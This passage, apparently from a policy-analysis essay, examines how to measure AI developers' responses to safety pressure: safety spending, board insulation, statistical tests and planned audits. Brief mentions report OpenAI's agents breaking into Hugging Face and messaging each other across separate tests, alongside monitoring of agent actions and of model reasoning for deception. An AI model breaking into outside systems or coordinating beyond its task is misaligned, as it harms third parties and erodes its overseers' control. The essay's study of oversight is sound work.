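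On 30 November, 45 days after the leak, Amodei published an essay with five proposals for legislation. Federal law would set minimum requirements and states could go further, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests. The government could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. These proposals go well beyond what Cimino had promised, and two careful scorers would disagree most about how to score them.

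| Demand | After Cimino's reply | After the essay, strict scorer | After the essay, generous scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave states free to pass stronger laws | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Make it easier to block a dangerous model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Require licences for evaluators | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The scorers agree on what Amodei wrote but disagree about whether writing it counts as conduct. For most safety decisions, an essay clearly would not count, since writing about longer testing doesn't make the testing longer. Here, though, the critics were objecting to what Anthropic asked of Congress, and an essay addressed to Congress is also a request. The strict scorer would reply that legislators work from bill text, that Anthropic had given them some, and that Amodei described the essay as only "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation"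 (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

The strict reading is the better general rule because it stops companies from raising their scores by publishing essays. According to the Russian report, Anthropic had not produced a final revised text by 22 October. Unless a new draft has reached lawmakers since then, the row should stay at 0.25 until the 90-day check on 14 January 2027. A revised draft that left state powers unchanged would raise the score to 1 on that point, and anyone with a copy could verify the change.

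According to the essay, Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment, and it planned to try a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model in research on its successors. These are changes in conduct, but the bill's critics had not asked for them, so they belong in a separate row for people who want AI developers to slow down. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the one Anthropic planned to try.

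The notes beside the bill's rows should mention at least two other possible causes of the shift. Amodei had already called for slower development in September, before the leak. The Democrats also won majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their win may have made it harder, from January, to pass a weak federal law that would override the states.

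On the public record, Anthropic's critics had much less leverage than OpenAI's. They had no votes and could not hold up its funding, so the pressure rests mainly on press coverage. A reply within two days looks very responsive to that kind of pressure, but it required little of Anthropic, which promised to redraft a bill that Congress had not yet taken up.

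## How to measure a change in safety spending

A company gives up very little by promising to redraft a bill. Safety spending is a better sign of what it will give up, because researchers and chips assigned to safety cannot work on the next model at the same time. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic warned investors in a draft of its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled staff.

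Some sacrifices for safety don't appear as spending. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. A delay can cost more in lost sales than a year of extra tests. An observer should record delays in the response score, not in the spending figures.

### Deciding what counts

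Most disputes over what counts as safety spending concern work that makes a model both safer and more capable. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and so easier to sell. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) conclude in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research.

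Other kinds of work protect the company as well as the public. Security stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model and rivals from copying a valuable one. Content moderation protects users from abuse and keeps business customers from leaving. Anthropic screens every action its internal AI agents take and blocks about one decision in 47,000, which protects its own systems from damage. Legally required tests make products safer, but the company has no choice about paying for them.

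Suppose Brackwater publishes these figures, in millions of dollars.

| Type of work | Last year | This year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research on understanding and controlling models | 30 | 27 |
| Training on human feedback | 40 | 70 |
| Security against theft | 25 | 40 |
| Content moderation | 35 | 60 |
| Tests required by law | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 130 | 210 |

Brackwater's safety spending rose by 62% under the widest definition and fell by 10% under the narrowest. If its researchers had spent the year asking for more work on controlling models, whether the company appeared to have listened would depend on the definition used.

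Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular public reports on how AI companies use their chips. They would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies can't avoid by relabeling their work. They would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than classify capability research as something else.

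Both proposals aim to slow AI development, so they most need to prevent capability research from being counted as safety spending. An observer who wants to know how a company responds to pressure also needs to avoid overlooking real responses. Under the strict rule, a company that doubled its human feedback training because its staff demanded it would get no credit. The best course is to publish a narrow total and a wide one, use the same rules in both years, and treat any conclusion that depends on which total is used as unsettled. Legally required tests belong in the totals only when the pressure came from a government.

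### What companies disclose

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%.

Anthropic called these estimates conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen's rule is even stricter because it would also exclude work that mainly served safety but improved capabilities a little. Anthropic also warned that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For example, a team of 50 people who read models' reasoning for signs of deception may need very few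 chips.

Data from a single week cannot show a change, and even a later increase could be misleading. Suppose AI carried out a quarter of Anthropic's research, measured by computing power, and 12% of that part went to safety. An overall safety share of 6% would then mean that 4% of the remaining research went to safety. If AI's part grew to 40% and both rates stayed the same, the overall share would rise to 7.2% without any decision to make safety a higher priority. Future reports would therefore be more useful if they gave both rates and the size of each part.

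Safety spending is harder to trace. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety research and described the returns on it as unclear, The Indian Express reports. It did include totals with which safety spending could be compared. The company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

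If the sample week was typical, Anthropic spent at most $537 million on computing for safety research in six months, or 6% of $8.95 billion. The actual amount would be lower because the 6% applies only to chips used for research, while the $8.95 billion also covers chips that serve customers. If half of the computing went to research, the figure would be about $270 million. Neither estimate includes salaries. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, by thezvi's reading of the public prospectus, so anyone who learns how many of them work on safety can calculate safety's share of staff.

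A company's statements about safety spending also depend on its audience. thezvi argues that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company has reason to understate its safety spending when selling shares and to overstate it when recruiting researchers who are worried about safety.

An annual report or prospectus is the place to start for Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX. US accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research and development costs but have no category for AI safety. A reader can therefore expect to find the denominator for safety's share of research and development spending in the accounts, but must look for the safety figure in a safety framework or a company's own posts.

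### The total and the share

Suppose a developer's research spending grows from $10 billion to $30 billion in two years, while its safety spending grows from $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion. Safety spending has risen by 80%, but its share of research spending has fallen from 5% to 3%. The company would be accurate in announcing the increase, as would critics who cited the falling share.

Whether total safety spending or its share of the research budget matters more depends on how the need for safety work grows. A tool that detects deception in one model may work on many others, so its cost need not rise with the research budget. But a company that releases three times as many models has to test three times as many, and 80% more money will not cover that. The share is therefore the better measure for testing, while the total is at least as useful for basic research.

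A safety share also changes with its denominator. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an invented company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for programs that check for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers. If all the other research is safety work, the company could report a safety share of 4% of all its computing power, or 6% of its research computing. If it counted the misuse checks as both safety work and research, it could report 11%. Each of these figures would be accurate, so an observer comparing two years has to make sure that both shares were calculated the same way.

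The effect of giving safety research more computing power also depends on where that computing power comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers during a period of very rapid progress. Taking the extra chips from customers leaves new capabilities on schedule, while taking them from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the model's baseline, moving chips from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

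These probabilities come from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show why an observer should ask for all three parts of the split. Suppose Brackwater uses 50% of its chips for customers, 46% for capability research and 4% for safety, then doubles the safety portion to 8%. Safety's share of research computing rises from 8% to 16% if the added chips came from capability research, and to about 15% if they came from customers. That difference could easily disappear in the measurement error, yet Brackwater would have slowed down, as staff had asked, only in the first case.

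### Elasticity

Economists use elasticity to describe how strongly one quantity responds to another. The elasticity of safety spending to pressure is roughly the percentage change in safety spending for each 1% change in pressure. An elasticity of 0 means the company did not respond, and 1 means its spending rose in proportion to the pressure.

This calculation needs pressure measured in real units, such as money at risk or the number of staff who sign a letter, rather than the strength ratings of 1 to 3.

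Suppose customers with yearly contracts worth $20 million ask Brackwater for more safety work, and a year later the customers asking have contracts worth $30 million. Over the same period Brackwater's safety spending rises from $40 million to $46 million. Dividing the 15% rise in spending by the 50% rise in pressure gives 0.30. But if both figures fell back to where they started, the same method would give 0.39, because the percentages would start from a different base. Logarithms remove the problem. If *S* is safety spending and *P* is pressure, then

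*E* = ln(*S*₂ / *S*₁) / ln(*P*₂ / *P*₁),

which gives 0.34 in both directions.

The observer can also calculate the elasticity of safety's share of the research budget. If Brackwater's research budget grew from $800 million to $1 billion, safety's share fell from 5% to 4.6%, and the elasticity of the share is −0.21. The elasticity of the whole research budget is 0.55, and the two add up to the 0.34 for safety spending. Brackwater's safety budget grew because its whole research budget grew, but safety spending grew more slowly than the rest.

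Elasticity is undefined when pressure starts at zero, so measuring the response to a company's first petition requires the response score instead. Two observations are also not enough to show whether spending would have risen without the pressure.

An observer should look at how a developer splits its computing power between teams at the 90-day check, and at its spending after a year. Anthropic has to book much of its computing capacity years in advance, so its total spending can hardly change within 90 days in response to a petition. A developer can move chips it already has from one team to another much faster.

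### Promises, teams, papers and ratings

Direct figures on safety spending are scarce, so people often judge it by substitutes. The best-known is OpenAI's July 2023 promise of 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years by the team that Jan Leike co-led. In May 2024, the month Leike resigned, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to that amount.

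Even a company that keeps such a promise may give safety less than the promise suggests. If Brackwater promises 20% of its chips when it has 10,000, it owes its safety team 2,000, which would be only 2% of the total if it had 100,000 chips three years later. A four-year promise also lets a company leave most of the work to the last year, whereas in Gan's baseline, safety work that takes chips from customers comes early. A useful pledge would name a share of all research computing in each quarter. Gan finds that promising a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities.

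Companies can redraw teams, so the size of a safety team is a less concrete measure than it seems. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Chen wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate, and said the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. The change also put their work under an executive responsible for research progress.

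The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, points out that nobody disputes that senior staff inside existing teams each take one kind of risk. Nobody appears to have lost their job.

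The newspaper reported that the preparedness team had been disbanded, while OpenAI said it still existed. In either case, the same people may have spent the same hours on the same work before and after the change. Constantin complains that no single team now has an overview of the risks, which would be a loss even if spending had not changed. A company can also enlarge a safety team on paper. If Brackwater moved 60 content moderators into a safety team of 40, the team would grow by 150% without doing any new safety work. An observer therefore needs a list of roles from before and after the change.

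Counting safety papers is useful because anyone can check the count. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 concerned human feedback, the kind of research most likely to make a product more useful. Excluding them would leave 49. None of the 80 covered the risks from AI systems interacting with one another, which became pressing two years later when OpenAI's agents began messaging each other across separate tests.

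A gap like that is informative, but the total number of papers is a poor measure of effort. A company can divide one project into three papers, or put "safety" in the title of work it would have done anyway. The count can also understate effort, because companies sometimes keep safety research private so that rivals cannot copy it and criminals cannot learn how to get round it. Delaney and colleagues also had to correct their count after errors in their code left out some relevant papers.

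Outside ratings are broader measures. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores the risk management that companies describe in their published safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives developers letter grades from a panel of experts. Both reward good policies and disclosure, which a company can improve by hiring a few capable writers. Some of these improvements are useful, because critics can hold a company to a published commitment, but they aren't evidence of more computing power or researchers for safety. Anyone comparing two editions of a rating should first check that the criteria stayed the same, since a change in criteria can raise or lower a grade.

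### When customers pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows why customers may fail to make a developer spend more on safety, even though they lose money when its model misbehaves. In the paper's economic model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers but the provider doesn't.

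The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency decides how much safety training to add using its own data, then competes for customers. The provider's training helps every agency, but less efficiently than the agency's own, because it is less relevant to the agency's work. If the provider does *n* units of training and an agency does *k*, the agency benefits from *k* + *n*^ρ units, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each agency has a target for this total, which rises with the cost of accidents, and does enough of its own training to reach it.

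While the agencies are doing some training of their own, extra work by the provider saves them money but does not make their chatbots any safer. The fee they will pay for it therefore depends on the training costs they save. If they pay a subscription, the provider's most profitable level is

*n* = (*m* φ ρ λ / λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ)),

where *m* is the number of agencies, φ is the provider's bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ and λₚ are the costs of a unit of training to an agency and to the provider. The model's safety before any extra training counts as *n* = 1. The cost of accidents does not appear in the formula.

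With ten agencies, φ and ρ both at one-half, and equal training costs, the provider chooses 2.5², or 6.25, units, which count as 2.5 units toward each agency's target. If that target is 8, each agency adds 5.5 units itself. If accidents then become twice as expensive, and doubling the training halves the number of accidents, the target rises to about 11.3 and each agency adds 8.8 units, but the provider still chooses 6.25.

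An observer who counted the agencies' growing losses as pressure would calculate an elasticity of zero for the provider. But the provider is maximising profit, as a board that answered to investors would want. A developer that does not respond to its customers' accident costs may therefore have an ordinary board.

The provider does respond when the agencies do no safety training of their own, because its work then determines how safe their chatbots are. Pressure from customers should therefore work best when they cannot fix the model themselves. Customers could also bargain together. In the example, the combined profit of the provider and the agencies is highest at 25 units, four times what the provider chooses. The agencies would gain enough to pay for the extra work, but each negotiates its own fee, so none has a reason to pay for training that also helps its competitors.

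Making the provider legally responsible for accidents does not always increase safety investment. If the law only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and safety investment stays the same. If the law adds new liability on top of what the agencies already bear, total safety work increases, provided that training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the new liability mainly reduces profits, and safety work may fall.

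Tsoy's model covers frequent, modest errors and excludes catastrophes. It also leaves out the provider's reputation, which gives a real developer some reason to prevent accidents whose losses fall on its customers. Even a well-organised group of buyers would have little reason to bargain on behalf of catastrophe victims who are not customers.

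## How to tell the board's effect from other causes

A developer can ignore a demand for reasons unrelated to its board, as the provider in Tsoy's model did. Before crediting or blaming a board, an observer has to estimate how the company would have responded to the same demand under a different board.

Regression does this by fitting one equation to pressure episodes from several companies:

response = company effect + period effect + *b* × pressure + *d* × (pressure × insulation) + error

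The response is an episode's score from 0 to 1, and pressure is rated by strength from 1 to 3. Insulation is 1 if ordinary investors cannot easily replace the board, and 0 if they can. The company effect is a company's readiness to give way, whatever the pressure. The period effect covers anything that moved every company in the same half-year, such as a scandal or an election. The error is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Each one-point increase in pressure adds *b* to the response at a company with an exposed board, and *b* + *d* at one with an insulated board. If companies with insulated boards respond less to pressure, *d* is below zero.

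Suppose Brackwater has a rival, Tarnfield, whose investors can replace the whole board every year. Both companies face a weak demand and a strong one in the same half-year.

| Term | Brackwater, weak | Brackwater, strong | Tarnfield, weak | Tarnfield, strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company effect | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Period effect | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *b* × pressure (*b* = 0.15) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
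| *d* × pressure × insulation (*d* = −0.10) | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected response | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Brackwater concedes slightly more than Tarnfield to the weak demand and much less to the strong one. Its response rises by 0.05 for each step of pressure, while Tarnfield's rises by 0.15, and the difference between these slopes is *d*. If Brackwater actually scored 0.5 on the strong demand, the error would be 0.05. Insulation has no separate term because the company effect already includes any difference that stays constant throughout the record.

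The equation assigns the same effect to every step of pressure. An analyst can estimate each step's effect separately, but this requires more episodes. Demands for more caution and demands for less caution also need separate regressions.

### What can mislead

Safety-minded founders may choose unusual boards, so a board's structure may reflect its founders' beliefs. If those beliefs only made a company more willing to give way in general, the company effect would remove their influence. But they can also change how strongly the company reacts to pressure. Suppose insulation lowers Brackwater's response to demands for caution by 0.10 per step, while its founders' worries about AI raise it by 0.08. The regression would estimate *d* at −0.02, and the board would seem to have little effect. When investors demand speed, the founders' worries would lower the response by 0.08 instead, and the estimate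 would be −0.18.

Meta offers a partial check, because it adopted supervoting shares long before it built large AI models. If *d* were about the same at Meta and OpenAI, the founders' beliefs about AI would be a less likely explanation. A change that founders did not choose, such as the court rulings in Kacperczyk's study of takeover protection, would be better evidence.

Companies also face different levels of pressure, and the pressure term corrects for that only if the ratings are accurate. Random errors in the ratings flatten the estimated slope. If the errors have half the variance of the true pressure, the estimated slope falls by a third. Brackwater's investors might make demands in private phone calls, which outsiders can only guess at, while Tarnfield's file public proposals. Even if both companies' responses actually rose by 0.15 per step, errors of that size in Brackwater's ratings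 would make its slope appear to be 0.10, and the analyst would estimate *d* as −0.05 when it is actually 0.

Rivals' moves affect every company at once, but the period effect removes this influence only if it is equal across companies. It may not be, because developers often copy one another. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, Rosenbacke and colleagues report. If OpenAI was following Anthropic, a decision made under one board raised the other company's score, and comparing the two companies would understate any difference between them.

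Open companies appear to concede more often than secretive ones, even when their actual rates are the same. Suppose Brackwater and Tarnfield each give way in four episodes out of ten, but Brackwater announces all of its concessions and Tarnfield only half. The public record would show 40% for Brackwater and 20% for Tarnfield. Counting announcements does not solve this problem, because statements about risk can lack substance. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports, found that most of the growth in statements about AI risk came from passages without specific controls or targets. In 2025, 4.3% of reports discussed the risk in substance, and only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed harm.

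Some companies change their decisions before any pressure starts. Suppose campaigners would object to ten decisions at each of two companies, Brackwater and Tarnfield. Brackwater changes six in advance and gives way on one of the other four when campaigners object. Tarnfield waits for all ten objections and gives way on five. Brackwater has changed seven decisions and Tarnfield five, but an observer who counts only responses to objections would record a concession rate of 25% for Brackwater and 50% for Tarnfield. The best protection against this error is to check a fixed list of decisions, such as the length of testing before each release, at every company, whether or not anyone has complained.

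### What six companies can show

Suppose three of six developers have insulated boards, and the observer has estimated the slope for each company. A placebo test checks whether chance could explain the gap between the two groups. The observer recalculates the gap as if a different three companies had insulated boards, and repeats this for every possible set of three. Hagemann (2017), in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, developed a version of this test that performed well in simulations with as few as three clusters on each side.

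The number of ways to choose three companies from six is

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20.

The one-sided p-value is the share of these 20 splits that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, in the direction the claim predicts. The real split always counts, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/20, or 5%, which is the cut-off researchers commonly use for a finding. Six companies can reach that cut-off only if every insulated company responds less than every exposed one.

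For example, the insulated companies' slopes might be 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12, and the exposed companies' 0.11, 0.16 and 0.19. The averages differ by 0.07, nearly half the exposed companies' average. But swapping the companies at 0.12 and 0.11 would give a larger gap, so two of the 20 possible splits have a gap at least as large as the observed one, and the p-value is 10%. An observer who would also have reported the opposite result, that insulation makes companies more responsive, has to double the p-value, so it can never reach 5% with six companies.

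The test also misses real effects. Suppose companies' slopes follow a bell curve, and insulation lowers them by one standard deviation, roughly how far a typical company is from the average. All three insulated companies would then have lower slopes than the other three only about a quarter of the time. If the effect were twice as large, this would happen about 62% of the time.

Ordinary investors can replace the board at Microsoft but not at the other five developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. There are only six ways to pick one company out of six, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, or 17%. Amazon and Nvidia also develop AI models, and their ordinary shareholders can vote directors out. Adding them would give five companies against three, with 56 possible splits and a lowest p-value just under 2%. Hagemann's method would then need a correction because the groups are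 unequal.

Even these figures assume that each split was equally likely. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) explains that such p-values are exact in samples of any size when the researcher knows how the subjects were assigned to groups, as in an experiment, but nobody assigned boards to AI developers at random. Hagemann also assumes that the groups are independent, which is false if developers copy one another. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) adds that tests of this kind perform poorly when one side's groups are systematically larger, which could happen if campaigners concentrate on the insulated companies.

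Ordinary regression software can make results look much more certain than they are when only a few units are treated. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data in which a treatment had no effect, with 100 untreated units and between one and five treated ones. A test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one treated unit, 22% with three and 15% with five. The usual method uses only the treated units to estimate how much their outcomes vary, and a single unit gives no information about that. A very low p-value from a study of six developers may therefore be a product of the method rather than evidence of an effect.

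### What more episodes add

An observer with six companies might hope to make up for the small number by recording more episodes at each. This helps up to a point. Suppose companies' average scores differ by about 0.15 for reasons unrelated to their boards, and single episodes vary by about 0.30 around each company's own average. With *n* episodes at each of six companies, the typical error in the gap between two groups of three is

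√(⅔ × (0.15² + 0.30² / *n*)).

| Episodes per company | Typical error, six companies | Typical error, twelve companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Unlimited | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Going from one episode per company to four removes more than a third of the error. After 25, further episodes hardly matter, because the remaining error comes from differences between companies. Twelve companies with four episodes each are as informative as six companies with an unlimited number. Similarly, *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) notes that the most common correction to standard errors, the usual measure of uncertainty in a regression, stays unreliable when the number of groups is fixed, however many observations each group contains. The paper cites a suggestion that 42 groups are enough, or as few as 20 if they are the same size.

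More episodes are still worth collecting because they improve the estimate of each company's slope, especially if they include both weak and strong pressure. They also allow separate results for demands for more caution and demands for less.

Comparisons inside one company are also possible, because a board can be insulated from some groups and not from others. OpenAI's board is well insulated from investors but not from its staff or two attorneys general. If OpenAI gives way to staff more readily than to investors who press equally hard, its founders' general attitude to safety cannot easily explain the difference, since the same founders are involved in both cases. The observer would have to define insulation separately for each group making a demand and control for the kind of group. Staff and investors also tend to ask for different things, so the comparison works only for demands of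 the same type, such as requests to delay a release.

### Before and after a change of control

An observer can also apply Kacperczyk's difference-in-differences method to a single company that changes its board, with other developers as the comparison group.

Suppose a trust takes over most of Brackwater's board seats, and the company's average response to demands for caution rises by 0.10 over the next year. At five rivals whose boards did not change, it rises by 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35, an average of 0.20. The comparison suggests that the new board made Brackwater less responsive by 0.10, but the gap could also have arisen without the board change, since one rival's score rose even less. Brackwater's rise is the second-smallest of six, which gives a p-value of 2/6, or 33%.

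Alvarez and colleagues describe two ways to judge a change at a single company. One uses other companies to estimate how much scores normally vary, which usually requires many companies with similar variation. The other uses the company's own past, which requires many earlier periods of stable conduct. If the observer ranks the quarter after the change against earlier quarters, a p-value of 5% requires 19 earlier quarters. For OpenAI, the 19 quarters before its October 2025 restructuring go back to early 2021, when few outsiders were pressing it about safety and the release of ChatGPT was nearly two years away.

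Four changes of control at AI developers look like natural tests, but each has a flaw.

| Change | Effect on insulation | What else changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's restructuring, October 2025 | Little change from investors, less from the attorneys general | Investors' profits lost their cap |
| Anthropic's Trust gains a board majority | More from investors | Little, but everyone knew it was coming |
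| Anthropic's listing, November 2026 | More from investors' votes, less from their lawsuits | Quarterly forecasts and much more disclosure |
| SpaceX takes over xAI, 2026 | Almost none | A larger and richer parent company |

OpenAI's new structure was a response to pressure from the attorneys general and investors, so it would count as a cause in the regression and as a result in the record of episodes. The company had also been negotiating since December 2024, and it may have behaved unusually well while two attorneys general were deciding whether to object. An observer could leave out those ten months and compare conduct before December 2024 with conduct after October 2025. The most useful evidence would be a change in how OpenAI responds to government officials compared with other groups, because the officials' formal power over it changed most.

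An observer could date the Trust's majority at Anthropic from the day it gained the right to elect most directors or the day its nominees filled most of the seats. The Trust then lost its working majority for several months in 2026. If responses changed when the majority arrived and changed back when it lapsed, that would be much better evidence of the board's effect than a single shift, because few other causes would start and stop on the same dates. But the lapse was short, and managers had years to adjust in advance because Anthropic had published the schedule for the Trust's growing power in 2023.

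Anthropic's listing changed too much at once to isolate the board's effect. A listed company must disclose more, so its concessions become easier to find even if it makes no more of them. The listing also came a few weeks before the first deadlines of a White House agreement on AI safety that also affects several rivals. A demand made on the first day of trading can't be given its one-year score until November 2027.

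xAI's move into SpaceX is more useful as a check on the method. Elon Musk controlled the AI developer before and after the merger. If its response scores changed sharply anyway, something other than the board must have caused the change, and similar shifts at the other companies would deserve more suspicion. SpaceX's own listing followed later in the year, so the period for this check is short.

### Records a company could publish now

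The regression needs better measures of insulation, pressure and response. *Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes a disclosure that would help with each, and a company could publish all three on its own without revealing technical secrets.

A governance map would list the people who can stop a large training run, block the release of a highly capable model, or prevent AI agents from operating outside a closed test environment. It would also show who can override them and which body must be told. The map would measure insulation in practice, whereas a charter gives only the formal position. If Brackwater's map showed that its chief executive could overrule the safety committee, the trust's four board seats would matter less than they appear to.

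A decision register would record each important decision before the company acted on it, along with who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse it. The public would see a summary naming the person responsible and saying whether anyone had challenged the decision. An outside supervisor would hold the rest, including the names of those who objected. The register would include decisions that no campaigner had heard of, so it would reduce the problems caused by secretive companies and by companies that act early.

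Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops. Suppose Brackwater's staff challenge ten decisions in a year and three change. The next year they challenge four, because most of them have given up, and three change again. The success rate has risen from 30% to 75%, although the company is no more willing to listen. An observer would need to know the number of challenges as well as the success rate.

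The third proposal is to publish how long the company took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team took to check it. The company would also say in advance which checks it must complete before the next step. If Brackwater's building time fell from 200 days to 100 and its checking time from 40 to 30, the ratio of checking time to building time would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 even though the checks got shorter. Staff who had asked for longer testing would have been refused. The paper warns that the ratio does not measure safety.

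Companies could manipulate all three disclosures by starting the building clock late, declaring a review complete before the reviewers understood the model, or listing stoppable actions that never applied. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an outside supervisor to keep the clocks and audit a sample of decisions. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. A larger problem for comparing companies is that the first volunteers will probably be those with the best records, so the observer would again be comparing open companies with secretive ones.

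### Audits and reports on the way

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. It is voluntary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

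These dates let an observer check whether each company kept its promises on time. The audits may be hard to compare, because the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Microsoft, the only one of the six developers whose investors can replace its board, did not sign. Nvidia could partly take its place. McDonnell and colleagues' results suggest that the new committees may also raise response scores by themselves.

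State laws will produce records that companies cannot withhold entirely. Illinois goes furthest because, unlike California and New York, it requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend on the result. The audit covers the company's compliance with the law's safety requirements and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

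Such an audit could settle many disputes over scores by showing whether a company had kept a promise of stricter controls. The Illinois law will also require developers to publish any important change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, with a justification. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Observers could use dated notices to match each change to the demands that came before it.

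Stelling and colleagues also provide a baseline from before the Accord. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and the totals ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Scoring the frameworks again would show which companies had changed their written commitments, but not whether they kept them. Using all twelve companies would also enlarge the small sample. If five had insulated boards, there would be 792 ways to divide the companies into the two groups. But the smaller developers attract few campaigns, so they would add little about how companies respond to pressure.

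Reports of safety incidents will be of limited use. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but the reports in California and Illinois are exempt from public records requests. California will publish anonymous yearly summaries starting in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025), and Illinois has until January 2029 to produce its first. An observer could use the totals to estimate the period effect, for example by checking whether a wave of incidents preceded concessions across the industry, but could not learn anything about a particular company from them.

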